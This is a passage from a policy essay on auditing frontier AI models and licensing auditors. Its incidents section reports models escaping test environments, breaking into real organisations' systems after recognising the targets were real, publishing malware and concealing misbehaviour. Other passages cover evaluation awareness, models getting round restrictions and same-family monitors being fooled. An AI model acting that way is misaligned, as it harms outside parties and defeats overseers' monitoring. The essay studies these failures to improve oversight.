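A test can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that models need for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

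Whether a result holds outside the test depends partly on which version of the model the evaluator used. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of OpenAI's models on a practice computer network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Testing only the public version has the opposite weakness, because the safeguards can hide abilities that someone who stole the model could use. An auditor needs both results and has to report which version produced each. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice,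 compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

Brundage and colleagues also report that when a company's servers are overloaded, it sometimes switches to a weaker version of its model without telling the evaluator. The evaluator may then be testing a less capable model than the one most customers use.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even a valid and repeatable test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeeds. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 failures.

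The auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in a million. That may be feasible for short questions, but not for tasks on which a model works for hours. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would complete 3,000 trials without a failure about 74 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's attempts resemble real use. But attackers look for wording that works, then reuse or share it, rather than choosing requests at random. So the auditor has to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and the result depends on how well they search. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Even thousands of failed attacks therefore can't rule out a weakness that one successful attack would prove.

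### What evaluators are allowed to see

An auditor who can look beyond a model's answers may find weaknesses that ordinary questioning would miss. Researchers distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can send requests to the model and read its answers. Cen and Alur consider this the minimum for any audit, because the answers undoubtedly come from the system being tested. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.
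- Grey-box access adds partial information about how the model produces its answers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. An evaluator can then sometimes see that a dangerous answer is possible without waiting for it to appear.
- White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity. The evaluator can change that activity, or retrain the model, to see whether hidden abilities emerge.
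- Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and records of decisions.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Brundage and colleagues count access to this "chain of thought" as grey-box, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count it as black-box in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A law that promised auditors "grey-box access" without defining it would invite a dispute over whether the chain of thought is included.

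In January 2026, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few could test models before release, usually through black-box access. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained a model.

Evaluators may have little time to test a model. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious weaknesses. A longer window can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

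*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from public statements with AI help and spot checks, shows how little time outside testers had before recent releases. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented window among recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the UK institute had three working days and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model without one.

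Access for at least one evaluator improved during 2026. METR (2026) had 10 business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR still had only half the time the EU's Code recommends.

Even with better access, an evaluation is not necessarily an audit. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it looked mainly at whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own policies, which is close to what an Illinois auditor must determine. These evaluators also lacked an auditor's independence. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied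 on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

A review of a whole company may reveal more than a series of short tests. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to its separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, completed in October using "much more internal information".

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would tell readers how much an audit could have missed.

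| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, the model's reasoning, some company documents | Abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box tests, internal records, interviews across the company, repeats of some of the developer's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
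| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

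In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could follow by mid-year if companies agreed on methods and how to protect their secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, partly because an AAL-3 auditor would need records that reliably account for a developer's computing power, so that the developer couldn't train a large model in secret. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates are very uncertain. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

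At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so these audits are best at catching developers who are careless but honest. This is a serious limitation for a mandatory audit, which also covers companies that would never have volunteered for one.

The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any level. Its detailed review of internal controls resembles AAL-2, but it gives auditors no explicit right to test models, which even AAL-1 includes. An auditor could do less technical work than METR already does voluntarily and still find that a company substantially complied. An expert could use the list of methods in the audit report to estimate how much the auditor might have missed, but other readers would benefit if the report also had to state this directly.

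### When the developer and the auditor miss the same fault

An outside check is most valuable when the auditor notices what the developer overlooked. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the probability that both miss a fault as

P(both miss) = a × b + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

Here a and b are the probabilities that the developer and the auditor each miss a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses a tenth of all faults. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and they both miss 1 per cent of faults. If ρ is 0.5, they both miss 5.5 per cent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Of every 100 faults that got past the developer, the auditor would find 90 if their errors were independent, but only 45 if ρ were 0.5.

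An auditor with millions of pages of test records may have little choice but to let an AI model read them. If the developer used the same model to check its work, both will tend to overlook the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an attack that hijacks one model also tends to deceive a monitor from the same family, and that AI judges prefer text they would have written themselves.

Hiring more auditors who use the same model hardly helps. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, misses are correlated because a shared component sometimes makes every auditor overlook the same fault. With the numbers above, about 5.3 per cent of all faults would go undetected however many such auditors the developer hired.

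Using a different company's model should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent opinions. People make correlated errors too, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that programmers had written independently to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

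The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Planting faults, as suggested earlier, could help a regulator estimate the real correlation, as long as neither the developer's testers nor the auditor knew about them.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed its case first, on 21 July. Several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

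Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the outside evaluation company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

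METR's June report had given some warning about OpenAI's models. It described GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in the test environment and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told the evaluators about attempts to get round restrictions and to make another copy of the model hide evidence. METR did not predict a break-in, and it called these discoveries a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. But it warned that a normal pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The warning matched OpenAI's disclosure loosely at best, since the report covered one model and the disclosure covered several.

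Outside evaluation did much worse at Anthropic. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, in an outside evaluator's test environment, yet neither company noticed until July. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three by the next day. The evidence had been in the test records for months, but nobody had read them carefully enough.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident in the same partner's tests. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the British and American government evaluators had for only a few days before its release. Even with more time, they probably would not have discovered the incident by questioning the model. They would have needed Anthropic's test records, which outside evaluators rarely received.

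Anthropic's first search missed this incident because it left out a set of transcripts. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. The second search was far more thorough, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so an outside reviewer should check a sample by other means. Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that every important record should list what it covers and what it leaves out, which might have exposed the gap sooner.

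Some problems appear only when a company uses a model for its own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. An auditor who reviews only pre-release tests could miss such cases. The incidents suggest that auditors may benefit as much from a right to search developers' records as from more time with the model.

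They also show that testing itself can cause harm. Evaluators often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so a poorly isolated test environment puts outsiders at risk. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A small auditor may struggle to build an environment secure enough for the strongest models.

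### What imperfect tests still catch

A test that misses most faults can still be worth requiring, because the developer can repair the ones it finds. OpenAI reports that internal and outside testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, in GPT-6 Astra. The company fixed weaknesses and retested the model to make sure that earlier jailbreaks no longer worked. The findings evidently changed the released product. But OpenAI describes the internal and outside testing together, so it isn't clear how many of the fixes resulted from outside testing.

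The fourth Anthropic incident is clearer evidence that outside scrutiny helps, because the company found it while preparing for METR's review. Outside evaluators also sometimes report problems themselves. According to Anthropic, the UK institute published an account of an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The disclosures also led Anthropic to raise its official estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic still released both versions. None of these cases shows an outside finding stopping a release, which would be stronger evidence that evaluators influence the most important decisions.

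A weak test can increase risk if people trust it too much. Suppose a test finds 30 per cent of dangerous faults, and monitoring after release catches 40 per cent of the rest before they do harm. Together they miss 42 per cent of the faults (0.7 × 0.6). If the developer drops the monitoring because of a clean test result, the test alone misses 70 per cent, which is more than the 60 per cent that monitoring alone would miss.

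The wording of the report can reduce this danger. "We found no evidence that the model gives dangerous help" sounds much safer than "we made 3,000 attempts, which can't rule out one failure in every 1,000 uses", though both could describe the same test. A law could require the second version and a list of the dangers the auditor did not test for.

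## Who may audit: lessons from occupational licensing

An auditor who doesn't know how to attack a model is unlikely to find its weaknesses, however much time and access the law provides. Lawmakers therefore have a good reason to restrict who may audit. But restrictions are often requested by existing auditors, whom they protect from competition. Illinois leaves the market almost open, while New York's S. 10373 and the federal FRONTIER Act would require government approval for some or all auditors.

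American states have far more experience with occupational licensing than with AI audits. Licensing laws forbid people to practise a trade without a state-approved qualification. About one in five American workers holds a licence, so economists have had many chances to study how licensing affects prices and quality.

### Screening and scarcity

The usual argument for a licence is that customers can't judge quality before they buy. If patients can't tell a trained midwife from an untrained one, both will earn the same fee, and few midwives will pay for training. A training requirement can solve this problem, and an exam can keep out people who would never be competent.

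Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licences mostly serve the profession, which uses them to limit entry and raise its members' incomes. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler explained why governments go along with this. He thought that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, because each member has more at stake than anybody else. If a licence raises the incomes of 1,000 opticians by $10,000 each and costs a million customers $12 each, the customers lose $12 million and the opticians gain only $10 million. The licence may survive anyway, because an optician will travel to the state capital to defend $10,000 and most customers won't notice losing $12.

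Both theories predict fewer practitioners and higher prices. Only the first predicts better work, so a study of prices alone can't settle the argument.

The effect of licensing on the quality of auditors depends largely on what the licence requires. Suppose 100 people want to audit AI models and 60 of them are competent. If the state requires a practical exam that 90 per cent of the competent candidates and 20 per cent of the others pass, it will license 62 people, of whom 54, or 87 per cent, are competent. If it instead requires a degree that is irrelevant to the work and that 30 per cent of each group lack, it will license 70 people, of whom 42 are competent. The degree requirement excludes 18 competent auditors, and the share who are competent stays at 60 per cent.

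### What licensing does to wages and jobs

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. Using a national survey that began asking about licences in 2015, the paper estimates that when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody, average wages rise by 15 per cent and employment falls by 29 per cent.

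Customers' willingness to pay rose by enough to offset about 80 per cent of the price increase, so if licensing added $10 to a bill, customers valued the improvement at about $8. Workers did worse, because their higher wages made up for only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value of the occupation's services by about 12 per cent, and workers bore 70 per cent of that loss.

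This seems to contradict Friedman, since the supposed beneficiaries lose. But states often exempt people who already work in the trade from new training requirements. These workers get the higher wages without the cost of training, which only newcomers pay. Kleiner and Soltas note that this fits with existing workers' frequent support for licensing.

The 12 per cent figure applies to occupations that some states license and others do not, so it is not a forecast for AI auditors. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, they estimated that a licence raises willingness to pay by 50 per cent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. Their method also assumes that poor work harms only the customer. They mention construction as a possible exception, because a badly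 built wall can fall on a passer-by. AI audits are an extreme case, since most of the people a missed weakness could kill have no part in choosing the auditor.

### When licensing improved quality

Studies of how licensing affects quality have reached different answers for different trades. Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson used data from an online platform where people hire tradespeople for home repairs. The platform showed customers when it had verified a tradesperson's licence, but this hardly affected whom they hired, while reviews and prices did. Where states had stricter licensing rules, customers received fewer offers and paid more, but were no more satisfied. Customers may not notice safety problems such as dangerous wiring behind a wall, so the study is better evidence about service than about safety.

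Larsen, Ju, Kapor and Yu found more favourable evidence on American teacher-licensing rules between 1991 and 2007. They judged teachers by how selective their colleges had been. Among secondary-school teachers, stricter rules, especially on academic coursework, raised quality by this measure at the bottom of the range without noticeably lowering it at the top. A selective college doesn't guarantee a good teacher, however, and the study did not show that pupils learned more.

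The best evidence for licensing comes from the midwifery laws that American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. These deaths are a better measure of quality than satisfaction or college rankings, because they are the harm the laws were meant to prevent.

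Midwives at the time differed greatly in training, and infection killed many mothers. Doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments would prevent many of these infections, so examiners could test for knowledge that saved lives. Customers of the repair platform, by contrast, could already read reviews of each tradesperson, so they learned little from the licence. Licensing seems most likely to help when nothing else screens out bad practitioners and the examiners know which skills prevent harm.

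AI auditing meets the first condition, because developers can't read reliable reviews of auditors and the public often can't read the full audits. It meets the second only partly. An examiner can check whether a candidate knows how to isolate a test environment, but nobody yet knows what training would enable an auditor to catch a model that deceives its developer.

### The 150-hour rule for accountants

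The closest precedent is an American rule on the education of financial auditors. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may audit the accounts of listed American companies. For a CPA licence, states used to require 120 hours of college credit (about four years of study), a national exam and some experience. In the 1980s Congress held hearings on why several companies had failed soon after receiving clean audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, hoping to prevent federal regulation, proposed raising the requirement to 150 hours, in effect adding a fifth year of study. It said this would improve audits.

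According to Barrios (2021, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*), 84 per cent of the AICPA's voting members backed requiring an extra year of study in 1988. They were already qualified, so they wouldn't need the extra year themselves. The AICPA made it a condition for new members, and state boards of accountancy then made it a condition for the licence. Florida had already adopted the rule in 1983, and every American jurisdiction eventually followed.

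Most states didn't require the additional courses to be in accounting. A candidate could take a second major or a few courses outside any degree programme. In Oklahoma, a bill requiring graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, and passed once legislators agreed to accept other courses. The rule therefore required new accountants to spend more time and money at university without ensuring that they learned more about auditing.

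States adopted the rule in different years, so Barrios could compare universities it already affected with those it did not. The number of students taking the exam for the first time fell by about 15 per cent. It had risen by 21 per cent in the year before the rule took effect, presumably because candidates were hurrying to avoid the rule.

The fall included strong candidates as well as weak ones, so supporters had less reason to welcome it. The number who failed all four parts of the exam fell by 14 per cent and the number who passed all four at once fell by 10 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The public gained little from the exclusion of the weakest candidates, who would have failed anyway, and was harmed by the loss of the strongest. Able students may have stayed away because they could earn more by doing something else with the year.

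The exam's pass rate did not show this. Suppose 16 out of 100 candidates pass every part. If the rule reduces the number who pass by 10 per cent and the total number of candidates by 15 per cent, about 14.4 out of 85 pass, or 17 per cent. The pass rate rises even though the profession has fewer strong recruits. A regulator of AI auditors that reported only a pass rate could overlook a similar loss.

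Barrios then traced the accountants' careers using about 17,600 online résumés from 11 states. He compared those with and without the extra year of study, matching people of the same sex who had entered the job market in the same year. Those with the extra year did not win promotion or become partners any sooner. They didn't stay longer at their firms or in public accounting, and the job descriptions in their résumés showed no sign of better writing. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit. At most, the extra year could have brought an early promotion forward by about three months.

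Promotion is an imperfect measure of an auditor's quality, because a firm may promote somebody who keeps clients happy by missing problems. But Barrios found that promotion and length of service were related to the quality of audits in each state. Accountants with master's degrees also rose faster, so the measure seems to pick up some differences, though those accountants may have been more able before they took the degree. His study shows that the rule reduced the supply of auditors with no visible gain in quality. It does not show that existing auditors earned more, because he had no data on pay or audit fees.

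Later research on the rule is also unfavorable. In *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (2023), Sutherland and two colleagues found that entry fell by 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others, apparently because they had less money for a fifth year. Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants?* reports that the same researchers found no reduction in misconduct. It also describes a March 2026 paper by Le and Shah, who found that accountants who had to take more accounting-specific courses earned less because they had more difficulty moving to other kinds of work.

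States have been undoing the 150-hour rule since 2025, though most of the new laws keep the 150-hour route as an option. Ohio passed the first law in January 2025. Later that year the AICPA and the association of state boards added a route to their model law that requires a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). About 42 states and Puerto Rico had changed their rules by June 2026, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025, since updated). Florida, the first state to adopt the 150-hour rule, was among the last holdouts. The mayor of Washington, D.C. signed a similar bill in August, subject to review by Congress (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*).

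States added the new route because they were short of accountants, not because of the research. The number of active CPAs in Vermont fell from about 1,400 in 2019 to about 1,200 in 2025. The AICPA supported the change, perhaps because the shortage had begun to hurt the firms that employ accountants. One student, who had just graduated with his 150 hours, told CFO Dive that lower barriers would bring more competition and make some work less profitable. His view is consistent with Stigler's theory that occupations seek regulation to limit competition.

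The fifth year probably failed to raise quality because candidates already had to pass an exam and gain practical experience. It added a cost without testing anything new. States were also slow to correct the mistake. Florida adopted the rule more than 40 years before any state passed a law to loosen it, whereas the models that an AI auditor has to test change every few months.

### Boards run by practitioners

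States usually let people in a trade decide who gets a licence to practise it, because dentists, for example, know more about dentistry than officials do. The drawback became clear in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began to whiten teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and the whiteners left the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the board of suppressing competition. The board replied that it was an arm of the state and so immune. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board,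 holding that a board controlled by active members of the trade has immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

For her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), law professor Rebecca Allensworth spent several years attending licensing board meetings, mainly in Tennessee. She describes boards that were strict with outsiders trying to enter the trade but forgiving towards colleagues who had harmed the public. Some doctors who had recklessly prescribed opioids kept their licences or got them back. Because she relies on meetings she watched largely in one state, her evidence can't show how common this is. But the pattern fits board members' incentives, since excluding newcomers protects their income, while ending a colleague's career gains them nothing and may mean having to face that colleague later.

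If boards that license AI auditors behaved in the same way, auditors would have little fear of losing their licences for passing a system that should have failed. Licensing would then limit the number of auditors without benefiting the public.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would issue the licences, so no board of practitioners would formally control them. But officials will need experts to write the criteria, and nearly all the experts work for developers, evaluators or audit firms. A sensible compromise would let practising auditors draft questions and give advice, but reserve the votes for people who don't sell audits. Governments also have some expertise of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out guidance in July 2026 (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Its members include the American, British, Japanese and EU authorities,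 and they don't compete for audit contracts.

### Who wants credentials for AI auditors

In November 2026 two people from audit firms publicly asked for rules on their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House accord for requiring outside assessments without saying who is qualified to do them. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai called for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments.

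Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Gujarat's cheap pollution audits showed that undercutting is a real danger. But a firm that only wanted fewer rivals would make the same argument, so legislators should look at what the proposed credentials require.

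The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded by people from Anthropic, offers the most developed commercial credential. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA launched a joint product in October 2026, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy.

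AIUC-1 includes technical testing as well as paperwork. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own AI products went through more than 900 tests to get the certificate, including attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. But the standard is for agents that businesses buy. A firm could be very good at testing whether an office assistant leaks customer data and not know how to test whether a frontier model could help somebody make a virus.

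The same organisations also profit from the standard in several ways. AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the firms that audit against it and sells insurance to companies that use AI agents. Selling insurance gives AIUC some reason to keep certificates accurate, at least for the losses it covers, but AIUC also earns more when more companies need a certificate. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, so when Desai called the joint offering a promising step, she was praising a product her firm can sell. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation.

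The AICPA's position is stronger still, because it writes the criteria for SOC 2 examinations and licensed accountants carry them out. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it began consulting on changes to those criteria in late October. If a legislature named the joint product as an acceptable AI audit, a team of machine-learning researchers couldn't supply it without an accounting firm. The 150-hour rule similarly began as a professional body's private standard and later became a legal requirement.

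Accountants have said that they want to help write the requirements. A joint report called the profession ideally positioned to meet the demand for AI assurance, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, summarised an AICPA report as saying that accountants should become "active players in developing the criteria". Their interest is reasonable, because they have long experience of checking evidence and documenting conflicts of interest, which many AI researchers lack. But auditor capture of the rules would begin with this kind of involvement.

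Technical evaluators have interests too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that "the AI evaluation ecosystem" set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. The paper's contributors include staff of AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, any of which might want the accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has also written its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

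AEF-1 is less of an entry barrier than an accounting licence, because it mostly concerns the terms on which evaluators work. A two-person group could meet it if the developer gave them proper access. AEF-1 would also stop evaluators from winning contracts by accepting less access than their rivals, a form of undercutting the public should want to prevent. But a group can meet every condition on independence and still be incompetent, so AEF-1 can't replace a test of skill.

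### Whom a licence might exclude

Accountancy could survive a badly designed entry rule better than AI evaluation could, because it has far more practitioners. When Barrios collected his data, more than 656,000 people listed themselves as CPAs on one networking site. Only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI safety full time. If there were 300 and a new requirement deterred 15 per cent, the field would lose 45 people, which could be as many as METR employs.

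If the EU's Digital Services Act had reserved audits for accountants, it would have excluded FTI Consulting, the only auditor in the first round to give a platform a negative rating on its main risk duties. This suggests that a narrow rule might exclude auditors who would report failures, but it is only one case, and FTI's audit had faults of its own.

fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model, unlike ordinary software, can give different answers to the same request. An unqualified auditor, such as an accountant who treated one clean test as conclusive, could wrongly pass a model in good faith. A poorly run test can also hurt outsiders directly, as the break-ins by Claude models showed.

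Irregular, the specialist firm whose test environment was at fault, would have met a requirement for relevant expertise, but an inspection of that environment might have found the open internet connection. Qualifications also don't keep auditors honest, as Gujarat's degree requirements for pollution auditors showed.

Higher fees, the usual objection to licensing, matter less for AI audits than for hairdressing or home repair. Large developers can easily afford them, and the evidence from Chile suggests that auditors with fewer competitors may even be stricter. Desai worries that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers, but current proposals for mandatory audits mostly exempt them. A bad licence would do more harm by excluding people who could have found a weakness that everybody else missed.

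One way to avoid this is to set requirements for the audit team as a whole, not for each member or firm. A team might need people who can test biological risks, attack computer systems, and check records and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations could form consortia or subcontract where they lack a skill. METR could then work with an accounting firm on one audit without employing accountants or becoming an accounting firm itself. But the accounting firm shouldn't always lead, because whoever holds the contract can decide how much testing to buy.

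### A licence or a certificate

Friedman preferred certification to licensing for most trades. Under certification, anybody may do the work, but only people who meet the standard may use the title. Customers who care about quality can look for the title, and those who want something cheaper can ignore it. If the certifying body becomes too restrictive, customers can hire somebody without the title. AI auditing already has voluntary certificates of this kind. In 2025 ISACA, an association of technology auditors, introduced an advanced credential in AI audit for experienced auditors.

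Voluntary certificates work when the customer wants a good auditor. A company buying an AI agent for its call centre probably does, because a failure would cost it money. A developer facing a compulsory audit may want an easy one, and could choose an uncertified auditor to get it. For catastrophic risks, the case for a compulsory auditor standard is therefore stronger than it was for dental assistants or home repairs.

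Assigning auditors would weaken that case somewhat. If a regulator chose the auditor, as in Gujarat's reform, it could use certificates as Friedman imagined customers would, preferring certified auditors but making an exception for an unusual expert. The regulator would not need a licensing law, and a restrictive certifying body would have much less power. Legal rules on who qualifies need to be more extensive when developers have more freedom to choose their auditors.

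A good compulsory standard would test directly for the skill that prevents the harm, so it would resemble the midwives' licence more than the accountants' fifth year of university. A regulator could plant weaknesses for candidates to find, as it might also do to check working auditors, and license the teams that found enough of them. This would take a good team a few weeks rather than a year, and wouldn't favour any profession. The examiners would have to change the weaknesses often, because candidates would otherwise learn to find the previous year's weaknesses.

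Existing auditors should take the same test as newcomers. Exempting them would let the firms that lobbied for the rule benefit from reduced competition without meeting the standard themselves. It would also remove the easiest way to check whether the test is any good. If METR, Apollo and the large accounting firms all took it and the most respected evaluators did no better than the rest, the test would probably be measuring the wrong thing, though their reputations might instead be undeserved.

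New York's S. 10373 wouldn't make accreditation compulsory until 2029, which would leave time for such a trial. Until then, the state could run voluntary tests and compare each team's scores with what the team later found in real audits. A few dozen audits wouldn't give a precise answer, but they could show that a proposed requirement was as useless as the fifth year before the state made it law.

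## How often to repeat the audit: lessons from recertification

Even an expert auditor can report only on the models and procedures that exist at the time of the audit. Lawmakers had little evidence for choosing yearly audits in Illinois or six-monthly reports in the FRONTIER Act, because nobody has yet compared AI audits done at different frequencies. Some professions have decades of experience with repeated checks through recertification, which requires members to renew a qualification periodically.

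People who recertify may do better work than people who don't simply because careful people are more willing to renew. If so, requiring everyone to recertify might not improve anyone's work. Suppose renewal has no effect on how doctors work, and 600 of 1,000 doctors are careful and follow a treatment guideline with 80 per cent of their patients, while the other 400 follow it with 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of the careful doctors renew and only half of the others do, the doctors who renew will follow the guideline about 75 per cent of the time and those who don't about 65 per cent, a gap of ten percentage points.

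### The end of lifelong certificates

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, who provide much of the general medical care for American adults. Its certificates lasted for life until 1990, when it began issuing certificates that expired after ten years unless the doctor completed a programme called Maintenance of Certification. At first, the programme consisted mainly of an exam and study modules. Doctors who already had lifelong certificates kept them. Researchers could therefore study the effect of the requirement itself by comparing internists of almost the same age who faced different rules because some had qualified slightly earlier.

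Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who were exempt. The doctors treated about 154,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Before 2001, hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented ran at 37.9 a year per 1,000 patients in the group that would have to recertify and 37.0 in the exempt group. Afterwards they rose to 61.8 and 61.4, presumably because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the requirement made a difference of 0.1 admissions per 1,000, with a margin of error from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. The requirement is therefore unlikely to have reduced these admissions by more than about 3 per cent.

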